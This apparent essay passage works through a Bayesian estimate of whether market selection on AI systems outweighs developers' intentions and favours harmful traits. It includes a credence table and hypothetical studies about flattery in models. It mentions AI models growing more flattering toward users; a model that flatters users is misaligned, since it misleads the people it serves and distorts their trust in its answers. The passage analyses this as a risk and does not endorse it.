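Suppose a reader in early 2023 was 80% confident that selection operates on AI, 50% confident that it would outweigh people's intentions and 50% confident that it would favour harmful traits. If we treat the three claims as independent, the reader's confidence in the whole argument was 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%.

Values near the middle of the combined ranges are 3 for the first claim, 1.5 for the second and 1.2 for the third. These would change the reader's credences as follows:

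| Claim | Credence in early 2023 | Ratio | Credence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection operates | 80% | 3 | 92% |
| It outweighs intentions | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| It favours harmful traits | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| **The whole argument** | **20%** | | **about 30%** |

Using the lowest ratio in every range gives 15%, and using the highest gives 49%. Both extremes require every judgement to be wrong in the same direction, and some of the rows probably still overlap. A rise to between 25% and 35% seems most reasonable, though someone who strongly trusts alignment tests could fairly end with the estimate they started with.

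The largest ratio has little effect. If only credence in the first claim had changed, from 80% to 92%, credence in the whole argument would have risen from 20% to 23%. Most readers already believed that products compete, so the emergence of a crowded market could not raise their credence much. The other two claims are much more uncertain, and the studies that best support them date from 2025 and 2026.

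A reader as sceptical as Boudry might have initially given the claim about selfish traits a 10% probability, and a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise that only to about 12%.

One good study could shift credence more than everything in the last two columns so far. Suppose researchers found that flattery was becoming more common in people's conversations while developers were reducing it in new models. That result might be three times as likely if selection outweighs intentions as if it doesn't, which would raise credence in the second claim from 60% to 82% and in the whole argument from about 30% to 41%. If they instead found flattery falling in both conversations and new models, and that result were one third as likely if selection outweighs intentions as if it doesn't, credence in the second claim would drop to 33% and in the whole argument to about 17%, slightly below where the reader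 began.
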